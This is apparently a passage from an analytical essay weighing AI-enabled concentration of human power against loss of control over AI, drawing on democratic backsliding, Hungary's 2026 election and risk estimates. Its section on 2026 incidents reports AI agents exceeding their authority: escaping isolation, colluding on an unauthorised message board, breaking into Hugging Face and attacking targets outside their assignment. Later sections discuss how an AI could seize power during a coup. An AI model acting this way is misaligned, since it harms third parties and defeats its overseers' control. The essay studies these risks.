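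Some people might also accept a bribe. If returns to capital became enormous, anyone who already owned a lot would get much richer, and Hadshar worries that such people would trade away their political rights, or their children's, for the money. Qureshi imagined more powerful friends promising them a share. They would no longer be able to punish those friends for breaking that promise.

The people best placed to prevent concentration may hope to benefit from it. In her profile, Hadshar observes that AI companies are each trying to be first to build human-level AI, and that the United States is seeking dominance in AI, although this encourages others to race. Warnings about concentration could also make it worse because, as she notes, people who think a rival is about to seize control have a reason to try first.

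Coordination could fail for these reasons, but it sometimes succeeds very quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, within days most of the staff had signed an open letter threatening to leave. Because the letter was open, each employee could see how many others had signed.

### Losing democracy gradually

Democratic backsliding is a better test than an invented example, because many people lose something when an elected leader removes the checks on his own power. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) found that coups against democracies became rarer after the Cold War. Five elected leaders suspended their constitutions outright in the 1990s, but only one did so between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Blatant fraud on election day also declined. Elected leaders more often weakened checks on themselves one at a time, by legal means, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement.

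In Turkey, for example, a 2010 referendum approved two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law gave the justice minister more control over judges' careers. Within six months, more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts.

Bermeo thinks such changes tend to provoke only fragmented resistance. Few people will march over electoral boundaries or voter registration. Judges and journalists may object, but the government can dismiss them as special interests. Leaders also tend to make such changes when they have majority support and the opposition is already weak. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) drew on 16 cases, none of which required advanced AI, and likewise concluded that small steps divide and disorient oppositions. They also attribute backsliding to polarisation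 and rulers' control of the legislature.

Gradual change does give opponents more time. Bermeo argued that people can win power back as long as some electoral competition survives, and she gave two hopeful examples from late 2015, Venezuela and Ecuador. Venezuela's opposition had just won a two-thirds majority in the legislature, but the supreme court and the president soon stripped the legislature of its powers. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa kept his promise not to run in 2017, and voters restored presidential term limits the following year.

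Opponents who see a danger early can still make things worse by overreacting. The political scientist Laura Gamboa compared Venezuela with Colombia in a 2017 article. Much of Venezuela's opposition supported a coup in 2002, which gave President Hugo Chávez an excuse to purge the army, and boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which left his supporters with every seat. Colombia's opposition relied mainly on Congress and the courts, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term.

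### How often democracies fail or recover

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54 per cent) no longer are. The chance that a declining democracy will fail may be lower than this, because countries that recover drop off the list, as South Korea and Mauritius just did. It may also be higher, because eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only this year or last, and some of them may still fail.

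The report comes from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that relies heavily on experts' judgments. Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in democracy. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, notes that today's declines are slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

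Many countries recover from declines in democracy. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Nord and other V-Dem researchers found that 52 per cent of declines since 1900 were later reversed, as were 73 per cent of those in the last 30 years. These figures include declines in countries that were never democracies. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr replied that most recent recoveries were soon followed by another decline.

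Rich, long-established democracies have a much better record. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. In *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Daniel Treisman concluded from historical data that a breakdown in the United States was extremely unlikely. These findings are strong evidence against an ordinary collapse, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the economy no longer needed citizens' work, because no rich democracy has ever been in that position.

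A democracy can also lose many of its checks without breaking down. Nord and colleagues downgraded the United States in 2025 from a liberal democracy to an electoral one, which has free and fair elections but weaker limits on the executive. Their measure of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in over a century. Their measures of elections barely changed, though they warn this may not last.

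### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote and two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to change the constitution without other parties' support. It adopted a new constitution and new election rules, and added four judges to the Constitutional Court. It also cut short the term of the supreme court's president, András Baka, after he criticised its judicial reforms. Under the new election rules, Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45 per cent of the vote. Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, and V-Dem no longer classes the country as a democracy.

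On 12 April 2026 Orbán lost in a landslide to Péter Magyar's party, Tisza.

| Check on the government | Under Orbán | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Fidesz could change the constitution without other parties | Tisza won 141 of 199 seats and gained the same power |
| Constitutional Court and president | Fidesz filled both with loyalists | Neither prevented the change of government |
| News media | The government's allies came to control most outlets | Independent outlets and social media still reached voters |
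| Elections | New rules favoured the largest party, but votes still decided the winner | The same rules favoured Tisza |
| European Union | It withheld billions of euros but could not remove Orbán | Magyar could campaign on getting the money back |

Magyar was a Fidesz insider until 2024, when he broke with the party during a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. Hungary therefore had both the defector from the elite that Qureshi expects and the shocking event that Bermeo says slow declines usually lack, but only after Orbán had been in power for 14 years.

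Months before the election, Orbán prepared for defeat by putting a trusted former chief prosecutor in charge of the Constitutional Court and giving the court power to block parliament from removing the president (Simon, *Hungary set for power clash as president rejects demand to quit*). The president, Tamás Sulyok, then refused Magyar's demand that he resign.

Tisza responded on 13 July by amending the constitution in a 139 to 6 vote that Fidesz boycotted. According to Lidovky.cz's *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta*, the amendment ended Sulyok's term, limited members of parliament to 12 years in office and required four of the 15 constitutional judges, including the court's president, to retire. It also restored the court's power to review laws on the budget. Sulyok signed it, saying he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law, according to a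 caption in The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026).

Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar* reports that Human Rights Watch thought the amendment resembled Fidesz's own methods. Baka defended it, arguing that such measures would be wrong in a normal constitutional state but that Orbán had captured the Hungarian state. In Libertatea's *Președintele Ungariei și-a semnat propria „demisie” prin modificarea Constituției*, he adds that Orbán's system was meant to survive an election defeat. Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes Magyar as beating that system with its own weapons. Tisza plans a new constitution, and Baka's defence will be much more convincing if that constitution makes future two-thirds majorities less powerful.

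Hungary's voters stopped Orbán after he had weakened nearly every formal check, but they needed an election he could lose and officials who accepted the result. Sulyok's signature mattered because other people in the state would act on it. If AI systems loyal to Orbán had been running the ministries and the police, Tisza's majority might have had much less effect.

### The Apex AI scenario, step by step

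The story of Apex AI in Hadshar's profile helps identify which institutions would have to fail. It begins in 2029, when Apex's AI matches human researchers and competitors catch up within months. This opening requires only that regulators fail to learn what Apex has built in time to prepare. That is easy to believe, because companies already use models internally before outsiders can test them.

The government then puts all US AI development under a secret Oversight Council, with Apex holding three of nine seats. Congress and the courts would have to permit this. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. But Congress might well grant that authority if it feared China enough, and the government has put executives in charge before. During the Second World War, businessmen still on company salaries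 helped to run American war production, although a Senate committee investigated their conflicts of interest.

It is less plausible that the other six members would let Apex supply the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers all at once. They would include officials and executives with good reason to distrust Apex. They might agree if Apex's systems were far better than anyone else's, but in the story its rivals are only months behind.

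In the story, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032 and the council decides how to redistribute income. Congress would have to give up much of its control over spending, which its members have strong reasons to keep. The timing is also very ambitious. If AI companies made the $3 trillion a year that Amodei imagined, and all of it were profit taxed at today's 21 per cent corporate rate, they would pay $630 billion, about an eighth of federal revenue in 2024. The American economy also triples by 2035 in the story, which would take growth of about 20 per cent a year from 2029.

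The president's retreat over the merger is more believable. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission can sue to block a merger, but a president who expects economic collapse can discourage them, and no institution would have to break the law. State attorneys general could sue instead, and in open court both sides' economists would question the council's forecasts. The evidence would therefore have to stay secret in court as well, which is possible if the government says that releasing it would endanger national security.

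By 2035, systems controlled by Apex and its merger partner filter nearly everything officials and citizens learn. For this to happen, the press, universities, opposition parties and the rest of the council would all have to fail together. Biased briefings for nine council members are plausible, since few outsiders would see them. It is much less plausible that no journalist, foreign government or disappointed competitor could get a warning through, or that the public would hear it and not care.

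If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 3 per cent chance of happening. Any detailed story is unlikely for the same reason, and Hadshar's profile presents Apex as only one of many possible paths. Power might become dangerously concentrated even without the last step, because a secret council that nobody outside could overrule would already greatly change how the country was governed.

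### How much time institutions have

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably transform society over decades, much as electricity did. They argue that building useful products takes longer than improving AI methods, and that changing how organisations operate takes longer still. Factories took around 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Law and caution also slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, legislators and courts will have time to respond to each problem as it appears.

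Adoption figures partly support them. One survey found that about 40 per cent of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to about 9 per cent in mid-2025. That growth is fast and has continued since, but a firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

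But power could concentrate even if most firms don't adopt AI. A leader who wanted to spy on opponents would need it in only one or two agencies, and a developer seeking a lead would need it mainly in its own laboratory. Adoption has been much faster in such places, including Anthropic's research teams and the Pentagon. If the rest of society adopts AI slowly, these few organisations may get further ahead.

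Models are also improving faster than organisations change, as Anthropic's recent jump on scientific research tasks suggests. Better test scores don't by themselves change how a tax office works, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out. But part of their argument depends on people having to adapt their organisations to AI, and AI that could do nearly all human work might do much of the adapting too. In late 2025 they published a joint article with the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. Both sides agreed that such an AI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon, but they disagreed about how likely that was.

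Hadshar thinks slower progress would rule out some dangers but not others. Without an intelligence explosion, a company could hardly build a secret robot army, but a president could still buy obedient AI if democratic checks were already weakening and suppliers did not jointly refuse to sell it. She also thinks damage to public understanding might matter more in a slower world, because such damage takes time to turn into power. She would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at today's pace, but she doesn't find that plausible.

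She isn't reassured by how slowly armed forces adopt technology either. An organisation that avoids a technology for years gets little practice in checking it, and may then adopt it in a hurry when a rival does. She would be more comfortable with a steady, moderate pace.

Legislators can be slow too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Five years would be quick enough if AI changes governments over several decades, but in the Apex story the company goes from its breakthrough to defeating the president in three years.

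## Is concentrated human power a bigger risk than loss of control over AI?

People who work on AI risk have limited time, money and political attention, which they have to divide between keeping power shared and keeping AI systems under human control. Knowing which risk is bigger would help, but "bigger" can mean more likely, more harmful if it happens, or harmful for longer. Extra work may also reduce one risk more than the other.

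### Comparing expected losses

Let p(c) be the probability that a few people gain extreme, unchecked power, and L(c) the share of the future's value that would be lost if they did. Let p(l) and L(l) be the same quantities for loss of control over AI. Concentrated human power has the larger expected loss if

p(c) × L(c) > p(l) × L(l).

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

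| | Probability | Share of future value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated human power | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Loss of control over AI | 5% | 100% | 5% |

An outcome that destroys half the future's value is as big a risk as one that destroys all of it, if the first is twice as likely. If rule by a few people would destroy only a tenth of the future's value, its probability would have to be 50 per cent to match the risk in the second row. People who agree about both probabilities can therefore still disagree about which risk is bigger.

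L also depends on how long the harm lasts. Suppose life under an oligarchy would be half as valuable as life in a free society. If the oligarchy lasted for ever, L(c) would be 50 per cent. If it had a four in five chance of collapsing within a century or two, and humanity's future is much longer than that, L(c) would be only about 10 per cent.

L(c) is partly a moral judgement, because people disagree about how much self-government is worth in itself. People who care mostly about those alive today may also answer differently from people who care about the distant future. For someone living now, loss of control might mean being killed, while rule by a few might mean a comfortable life without political rights.

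Even if the expected losses are equal, the next hundred researchers might do more good on one risk than on the other. If they could cut either p(c) from 10 to 9 per cent or p(l) from 5 to 4.8 per cent, the first would save 0.5 per cent of the future's value and the second 0.2 per cent.

### Rankings and personal estimates

80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI first among the world's problems and puts AI-enabled power concentration in its highest-priority group. It argues that some of the same dynamics could let either misaligned AI systems or the people controlling AI seize power. Davidson has said that AI-enabled coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected.

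Others think loss of control is a much bigger risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI, one much more capable than any person, the goals its makers want. They conclude that anyone who built one with anything like today's methods would lose control of it, and everyone would die. If they are right, nobody could use a superintelligence to rule the world for long, and people could concentrate power only with weaker AI.

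The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a much lower estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He broke the danger into six conditions and assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
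| Some misaligned systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5 per cent, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His method makes it easy to see where a critic disagrees, and there is no equally well-known breakdown for power concentration.

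Some widely quoted estimates are less useful for this comparison. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, as putting the chance of human extinction through loss of control at 50 per cent. It also quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Amodei's figure combines failures of the AI itself with failures by people, organisations and countries, so it doesn't show which worries him more.

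The people who give the highest estimates for power concentration think less has to go wrong for it to happen than for loss of control. A 2026 online essay argues that loss of control requires AI systems whose bad goals are both powerful and hard to correct, while concentration requires only that AI makes its owners more productive, that their advantage compounds, and that politics responds too slowly. The essay estimates a 55 to 65 per cent chance of a stable autocracy within 20 years, which it defines as no more than ten organisations controlling over 60 per cent of the world's economic power in a way that democratic politics can't reverse.

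A simulation supports the essay's argument. In it, AI developers gain power as their technical lead grows and AI replaces more workers. The public recognises the problem about a year and a half after unemployment rises, and legislation takes another two and a half years. Lobbying then weakens the laws. For example, if companies have captured 90 per cent of a policy's enforcement, a policy at 80 per cent of full strength has only 8 per cent of its full effect. In the base case, the chance to intervene disappears around 2027, although developers don't reach a 60 per cent share of power until between 2031 and 2041, depending on how fast AI replaces jobs.

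The simulation's results depend mostly on its assumptions. It assumes that capture grows with lobbying budgets, but AI companies lost several important political fights in 2026 despite heavy spending. It also treats rival developers as roughly one bloc, leaves out limits on electricity, and uses a 60 per cent threshold that the author simply chose. The author thinks the dates could be wrong by three to five years, which is longer than the time left to intervene. The essay's probabilities don't fit together either. It gives 15 per cent to competing autocracies, 10 per cent to a sudden public awakening, 10 per cent to physical limits on AI and 15 per cent to successful early reform. If these are separate outcomes, at most 50 per cent remains for stable autocracy. But the essay also argues that concentration needs fewer things to go wrong than loss of control does. That argument doesn't depend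 on the simulation, and is a good reason to think p(c) could be higher than p(l).

### What surveys asked

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 respondents, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question didn't specify who would end up in power. Some respondents may have excluded dictatorship because a dictator is human, while others may have included it because nearly everyone else would be powerless.

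Small changes in wording made a large difference. Katja Grace and colleagues, who reported the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked other respondents about the same outcome but named human inability to control AI as the cause. Their median answer was higher, at 10 per cent, even though the outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined. The choice of respondents matters even more. When researchers put an adapted version of the first question to people arriving at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent.

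Grace and colleagues also asked which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. Seventy-three per cent of respondents chose authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. That scenario was among the five most worrying, while a powerful AI with badly chosen goals was not. This is some evidence that AI researchers take human misuse of power seriously, but people can be more concerned about a common harm than about a rare catastrophe. A government that controls its own population also has much less power than a group that rules the world.

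Forecasters gave lower estimates in a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. These figures exclude AI takeovers that people survive.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and participants could see each other's answers and reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, both if practices stayed the same and if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

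| Risk | Chance if practices stay the same | Chance with cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |

The difference between 18 and 17 per cent is far too small to matter, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for centralisation alone runs from about 12 to 25 per cent. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the two figures come from partly different groups. The top row doesn't settle the comparison either, because dangerous capabilities could cause harm through malicious people as well as misaligned AI.

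The definitions are a bigger problem. "Catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or authoritarian lock-in, so an expert who expected only economic damage could give the same answer as one who expected a permanent world dictatorship. The category for power also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much more common than rule by a few. Saeri and colleagues warn that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

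No well-known survey or forecasting tournament has had the same people estimate both the chance that a few people will gain lasting control of the world and the chance that AI systems will. The existing surveys therefore give little reason to treat either risk as clearly more probable.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* found no agreement among experts about how likely loss of control was, though it cited a broad consensus that AI systems at the time weren't capable enough to cause it. Events in 2026 have added evidence that none of these surveys could take into account.

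Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

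Other developers and testers had similar problems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that badly configured tests had led Anthropic's models to break into real organisations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reported on simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute. An early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages count only completed attacks, so Astra may have been more skilled rather than more inclined to attack.

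The July incident is strong evidence that AI agents can go well beyond their instructions and cooperate in ways their developer didn't plan. It also shows that a developer may not always notice quickly. But OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what they were doing, so people could still correct them. Nothing METR reported suggests that the agents wanted lasting power or had a plan for keeping it. They were also taking a test that involved hacking, which makes their behaviour weaker evidence about agents that do accounts or book travel. The incident is a reason to raise p(l), but we can learn little from it about whether agents could defeat a determined human response.

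### Extinction and rule by a few

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain meaningful influence over the long-term future. They argue that evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster isn't enough to show that it could kill everyone, because people live in many places and can adapt.

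An AI takeover might therefore leave survivors. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that even without extinction, people would lose power and the future would probably be much less good. L(l) could still be close to 100 per cent if the AI systems did nothing valuable with the future, or much lower if they treated people well or lived valuable lives themselves.

The range of outcomes under human rulers is at least as wide. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, but other rulers might let people live in luxury. If the world economy grew a hundredfold and its rulers gave everyone else 1 per cent of the output, those people would together have as much as the world produces today. Rulers who were certain of staying in power would also have less reason to censor or torture critics, as 80,000 Hours points out, though some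 might do so out of spite or fanaticism.

Even under generous rulers, fewer people's values would shape the future, and the rulers might never question their own. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. A Roman emperor could have been generous to his subjects and still have seen nothing wrong with slavery. Such blind spots could make L(c) large even under well-meaning rulers.

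### Whether human rulers would share our values

In what he calls a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He questions the assumption that a human ruler would share more of people's values, which leads many to prefer a human ruler to an AI one. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI for being helpful, honest and kind, and can monitor its behaviour much more closely than society can monitor a person's.

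But someone who seizes the world is unlikely to be an average human. Davidson expects such people to be unusually self-obsessed, and worries that they might be sadistic or want revenge. An AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to make people suffer. If a ruler created enough suffering, the future could be worse than no future, and L(c) would be more than 100 per cent.

An AI that seizes power is also unlikely to be average, since a takeover would mean that its developers had failed to make it safe. Davidson thinks they might have given the AI fairly good goals but failed to make it accept correction from people. But he acknowledges that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, which reward getting things done rather than being kind. An AI with those drives might use the future for something people would find worthless.

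Readers challenged the argument of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* in comments on its LessWrong copy. One argued that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, citing a system that was meant to identify tumours but learned to identify measuring rulers. The reader expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand. The reader also argued that hardly any competent human wants humanity to die out, while an AI might cause extinction in pursuit of many different goals.

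Another commenter replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if AI could have replaced everyone he needed. Others doubted that a ruler would want this, because so much of what people want, such as being loved or feared, has to come from other people. One reply was that AI companions might be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human.

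The incidents of 2026 make Davidson's argument from today's models less convincing. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to behave well in conversation, yet some of those models attacked other people's computers while working on a task. That doesn't make the models cruel, but politeness in conversation is poor evidence of how an AI would rule the world. There is much more evidence about how people use unchecked power, and they have often used it terribly. On balance, human rule still seems less likely than AI rule to end in extinction, but more likely to involve deliberate cruelty.

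### How long a regime could last

People who survive a dictatorship may eventually overthrow it, whereas extinction is final. Dictatorships have usually been vulnerable to the people who help run them. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

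A dictator with AI staff and an automated economy would have much less to fear from either group. Even the dictator's death might not change much if AI systems went on following his wishes. As 80,000 Hours notes, a power that ruled the world would also have no foreign enemies.

Even very stable regimes can fall given enough time. The following table assumes that a regime has the same chance of collapse every year.

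| Chance of collapse each year | Still in power after 100 years | Still in power after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% |

A regime with a 0.1 per cent chance of collapse each year would seem permanent to anyone living under it, but it would probably collapse within a few thousand years. If humanity could survive for millions of years, such a regime would affect only a tiny part of the future, unless it first did something irreversible, such as killing most people. Concentrated power therefore has to be extremely stable before its L(c) comes close to that of extinction. People who care mainly about the next few generations have much less reason to distinguish between a thousand years of oligarchy and permanent oligarchy.

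Such stability would be hard to achieve. If a ruler wanted AI systems to carry out his wishes forever, each generation of AI would have to pass those wishes on accurately to the next, long after anyone who understood them had died. If the systems drifted from his wishes, control would pass from the dead ruler to the AI. The most permanent forms of human rule therefore require an especially reliable way to control AI.

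### How each risk changes the other

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, most people would lose control under an AI-assisted dictatorship even if the AI did exactly what the dictator wanted. If loss of control means only that nobody responsible for the AI can correct it, then it is a separate risk from concentrated human power, though each can make the other more or less likely.

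An attempt to seize power with AI would give misaligned systems an excellent opportunity to take power themselves. The leader of a coup couldn't ask many people to check what the AI was doing, because most would oppose the coup. He would also have to give the AI access to weapons or government networks and hide its activities from auditors. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take over when he did, or keep him as a figurehead while he was useful, and he might still believe he was in charge.

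80,000 Hours suggests that doubts about AI's loyalty could make ambitious people less willing to rely on it, and some may decide that a coup is too dangerous. The Hugging Face incident should add to those doubts, because a swarm of agents that ignores the limits of a test might also ignore a would-be dictator. But this deterrent would weaken as AI became more reliable. Research that makes AI obey its operators protects against loss of control, but by itself it also gives a small group a better tool for ruling everyone else.

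Concentration might also reduce the risk of loss of control because a developer with no rivals could take its time over safety without being overtaken. If only one actor had the most dangerous AI, terrorists would also find it harder to make weapons with it. But companies and countries could compete more recklessly while fighting to be the one that survived, and a coup inside one country would not end its race with other countries.

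Taken too far, this reasoning makes a human takeover look like a safety measure. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value, while a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of it and rule out a later AI takeover. A human takeover would then seem to be an improvement whenever the risk of an AI takeover was above 10 per cent.

The calculation goes wrong if a human takeover can succeed only where AI is already fairly safe. Imagine that there is an even chance of living in one of two worlds:

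- In the safe world, AI does what people want, and the risk of an AI takeover is 2 per cent.
- In the unsafe world, AI has goals of its own, and the risk is 30 per cent.

A human takeover would probably do more harm than good in either world, even though the simple argument, which uses the average risk of 16 per cent, supports one. In the safe world, the takeover would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value to remove a 2 per cent risk. In the unsafe world, the AI would probably keep the power it had seized for the coup's leader, so the attempt would cause the loss of control it was supposed to prevent. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever successful coups happen mostly in worlds with little risk from AI itself.

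### Where extra effort would help

Far fewer people work on AI-enabled power concentration than on loss of control. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on it at a handful of organisations, few of them full time. As of September 2025, the only public grant programme it knew of was worth $4 million. The leading AI companies and several governments, by contrast, employ teams to keep AI systems under control.

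A smaller risk can be the better one to work on if fewer people are working on it. As a rough illustration, suppose 50 people work on concentration of power and 1,000 on loss of control, and that an extra worker's contribution is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. If the risks were the same size and equally easy to reduce, an extra worker would achieve 20 times as much on concentration of power. If the expected loss from concentration of power were only a tenth as large, the extra worker would still achieve twice as much there.

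This depends on whether anything useful can be done. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, cost-effective efforts reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe from centralised power by about two fifths, and from misaligned AI by nearly half. The difference is small, and the survey didn't ask about specific measures. One expert surveyed called centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are also best placed to benefit from it. Technical work on alignment also has an advantage over political work, because most developers want their AI to be controllable but some may not want limits on their own power.

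Which risk a person should work on may also depend on their skills. A constitutional lawyer probably can't do much to make a neural network obey instructions, but might be able to write a law that stops a president from giving it illegal ones. A machine-learning researcher who moved into constitutional law would have to start again. For people like these, what they can contribute to each problem may matter more than whether someone estimates the risk at 5 or 10 per cent.

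## Measures that would spread power, and what each puts at risk

Most measures that take power from one group give some of it to another. A law that lets the government block a dangerous AI model, for example, weakens the company that built it and strengthens whoever runs the government. 80,000 Hours lists about ten measures against extreme concentration of power and says that nobody knows how much of the problem they would solve, even together.

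### Wider access to strong models

If a few people have much better AI than everyone else, the most direct remedy is to let more people use it. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. A congressional committee could then check a company's forecasts with an equally good model. In the story of Apex AI, nobody outside the council could do this.

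In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes that anyone facing a prosecution, a regulatory penalty or similar government action should have a legal right to use AI at least as capable as the AI the government used against them. This would help defendants and small businesses most. It would do less about a government that used AI to choose whom to investigate, because people often don't know they are being investigated.

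Open-weight models spread power further, because nobody needs the developer's permission to keep using them. But the developer can't recall a model that turns out to help people make weapons, and users can remove its safeguards. Open models are usually only months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a dangerous capability may not delay its spread for long.

Publishing a model also doesn't share out the chips that run it. If two groups have the same model but one can run a million copies and the other a hundred, the first has ten thousand times as much AI labour. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Within a country, a public computing centre could serve universities, courts and newspapers that can't afford their own. The government would gain power over those users if it decided who got computing time, so an independent body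 would need to allocate it.

Safety rules can work against open models. Amodei wants a qualified third party to test frontier models, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have copied, so regulators would have to be stricter with open models before release. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his proposal to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generic ones. The worry about motives is reasonable, but a generic drug copies one that regulators have already approved, while a new open model may have dangerous capabilities that nobody has tested.

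### Buying from several suppliers

A government that buys AI from several companies depends less on any one of them and is less exposed if one company's model has a hidden loyalty. But officials who can switch suppliers can also avoid one that refuses them, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggested.

Suppose each company's AI would refuse a particular illegal order 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

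| Arrangement | Chance that some AI carries out the order |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 30% |
| Four suppliers, and the leader can use any of them | 76% |
| Two suppliers, and both systems have to agree | 9% |

These numbers are invented, and real models might fail together because developers train them in similar ways. But the difference between the last two rows matters. Having more suppliers protects a government against a disloyal company. To protect the public against a disloyal leader, the law would also have to require more than one system to approve a serious action. That would slow decisions, which is acceptable for a tax investigation but probably not for missile defence.

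### Disclosure, auditors and whistleblowers

Outsiders can't object to something they don't know about. 80,000 Hours wants companies to disclose what their models can do, how they use them and what principles they train them to follow. It also wants auditors to check models for hidden loyalties. These audits would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since they could reveal goals that nobody intended.

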